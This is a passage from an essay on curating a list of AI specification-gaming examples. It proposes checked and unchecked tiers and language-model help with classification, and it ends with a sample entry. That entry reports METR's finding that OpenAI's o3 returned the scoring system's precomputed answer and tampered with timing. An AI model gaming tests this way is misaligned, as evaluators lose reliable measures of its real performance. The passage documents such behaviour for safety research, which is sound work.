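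The master list could divide the work in the same way. The public form would ask for a link, a sentence on what happened, and whether the submitter saw it themselves. The submitter is best placed to answer that last question, and it takes only a few seconds. Editors or other volunteers would fill in the rest.

Language models could save some of that time. The AI Incident Database has tried using them to classify reports, mainly to cope if the number of reports grows. On a list like Krakovna's, a model could suggest the passage to quote, and a text search would show at once whether the words are in the source. A person would still have to read the passage to judge whether it supports the entry.

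The list would also have two tiers. New examples would go into an unchecked tier the day they were submitted, so contributors would see their work published immediately. An entry would move to the checked tier once someone had filled in the fields. Existing entries would start as unchecked, and editors would begin with the most quoted ones. The AI Incident Database offers a precedent for keeping two classes, since it separates incidents from issues, but it doesn't divide them by the strength of the evidence.

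The editor can keep the tiers on separate sheets, publish a separate total for each, and put the word "unchecked" in the description, so that people are less likely to quote the unchecked tier as if it were the checked one. Entries may stay unchecked for years because nobody gets round to them, but readers would still know which examples somebody had compared with a source.

### A model entry

The entry below applies the fields to one of METR's examples from 2025. In a live list, the rows for the source and the archived copies would also contain their web addresses.

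| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Title | Copied answer |
| Description | OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Instead of doing the calculation, its program found the correct answer that the scoring system had already worked out and returned it. It also interfered with the timing, so that it seemed to run almost instantly. |
| Observer | METR, an outside evaluator, which ran the test. First-hand. |
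| Kind of source | Evaluator's own report, with a full transcript |
| Original source | *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 5 June 2025 |
| Credit | None; taken directly from the report |
| Key sentence | "find the correct answer that the scoring system already calculated and returns that" |
| Where to find it | Example 1 in the Substack copy, under "What we've observed" |
| Archived copies | The website version, the Substack copy and the transcript |
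| Objective as written | Write a fast program whose output matches a known correct answer. This is METR's summary; the full instruction should be copied from the transcript. Training reward: not published. |
| Cause | Known: the program could reach the stored answer and interfere with the timing. Potential: training had rewarded similar tricks, as METR believes. |
| Classification rule | METR counts exploiting the scoring code or task set-up to get a higher score, instead of solving the problem. |
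| Frequency | One run shown. The 0.7% in the report is for an earlier version of o3 on a whole set of tasks, so it doesn't apply here. |
| Date last checked | 7 October 2026, against the report |
| Next step | Compare the description with the transcript and copy the full instruction. |
| Tier | Unchecked until the next step is complete |
| Change log | 7 October 2026: entry created. |
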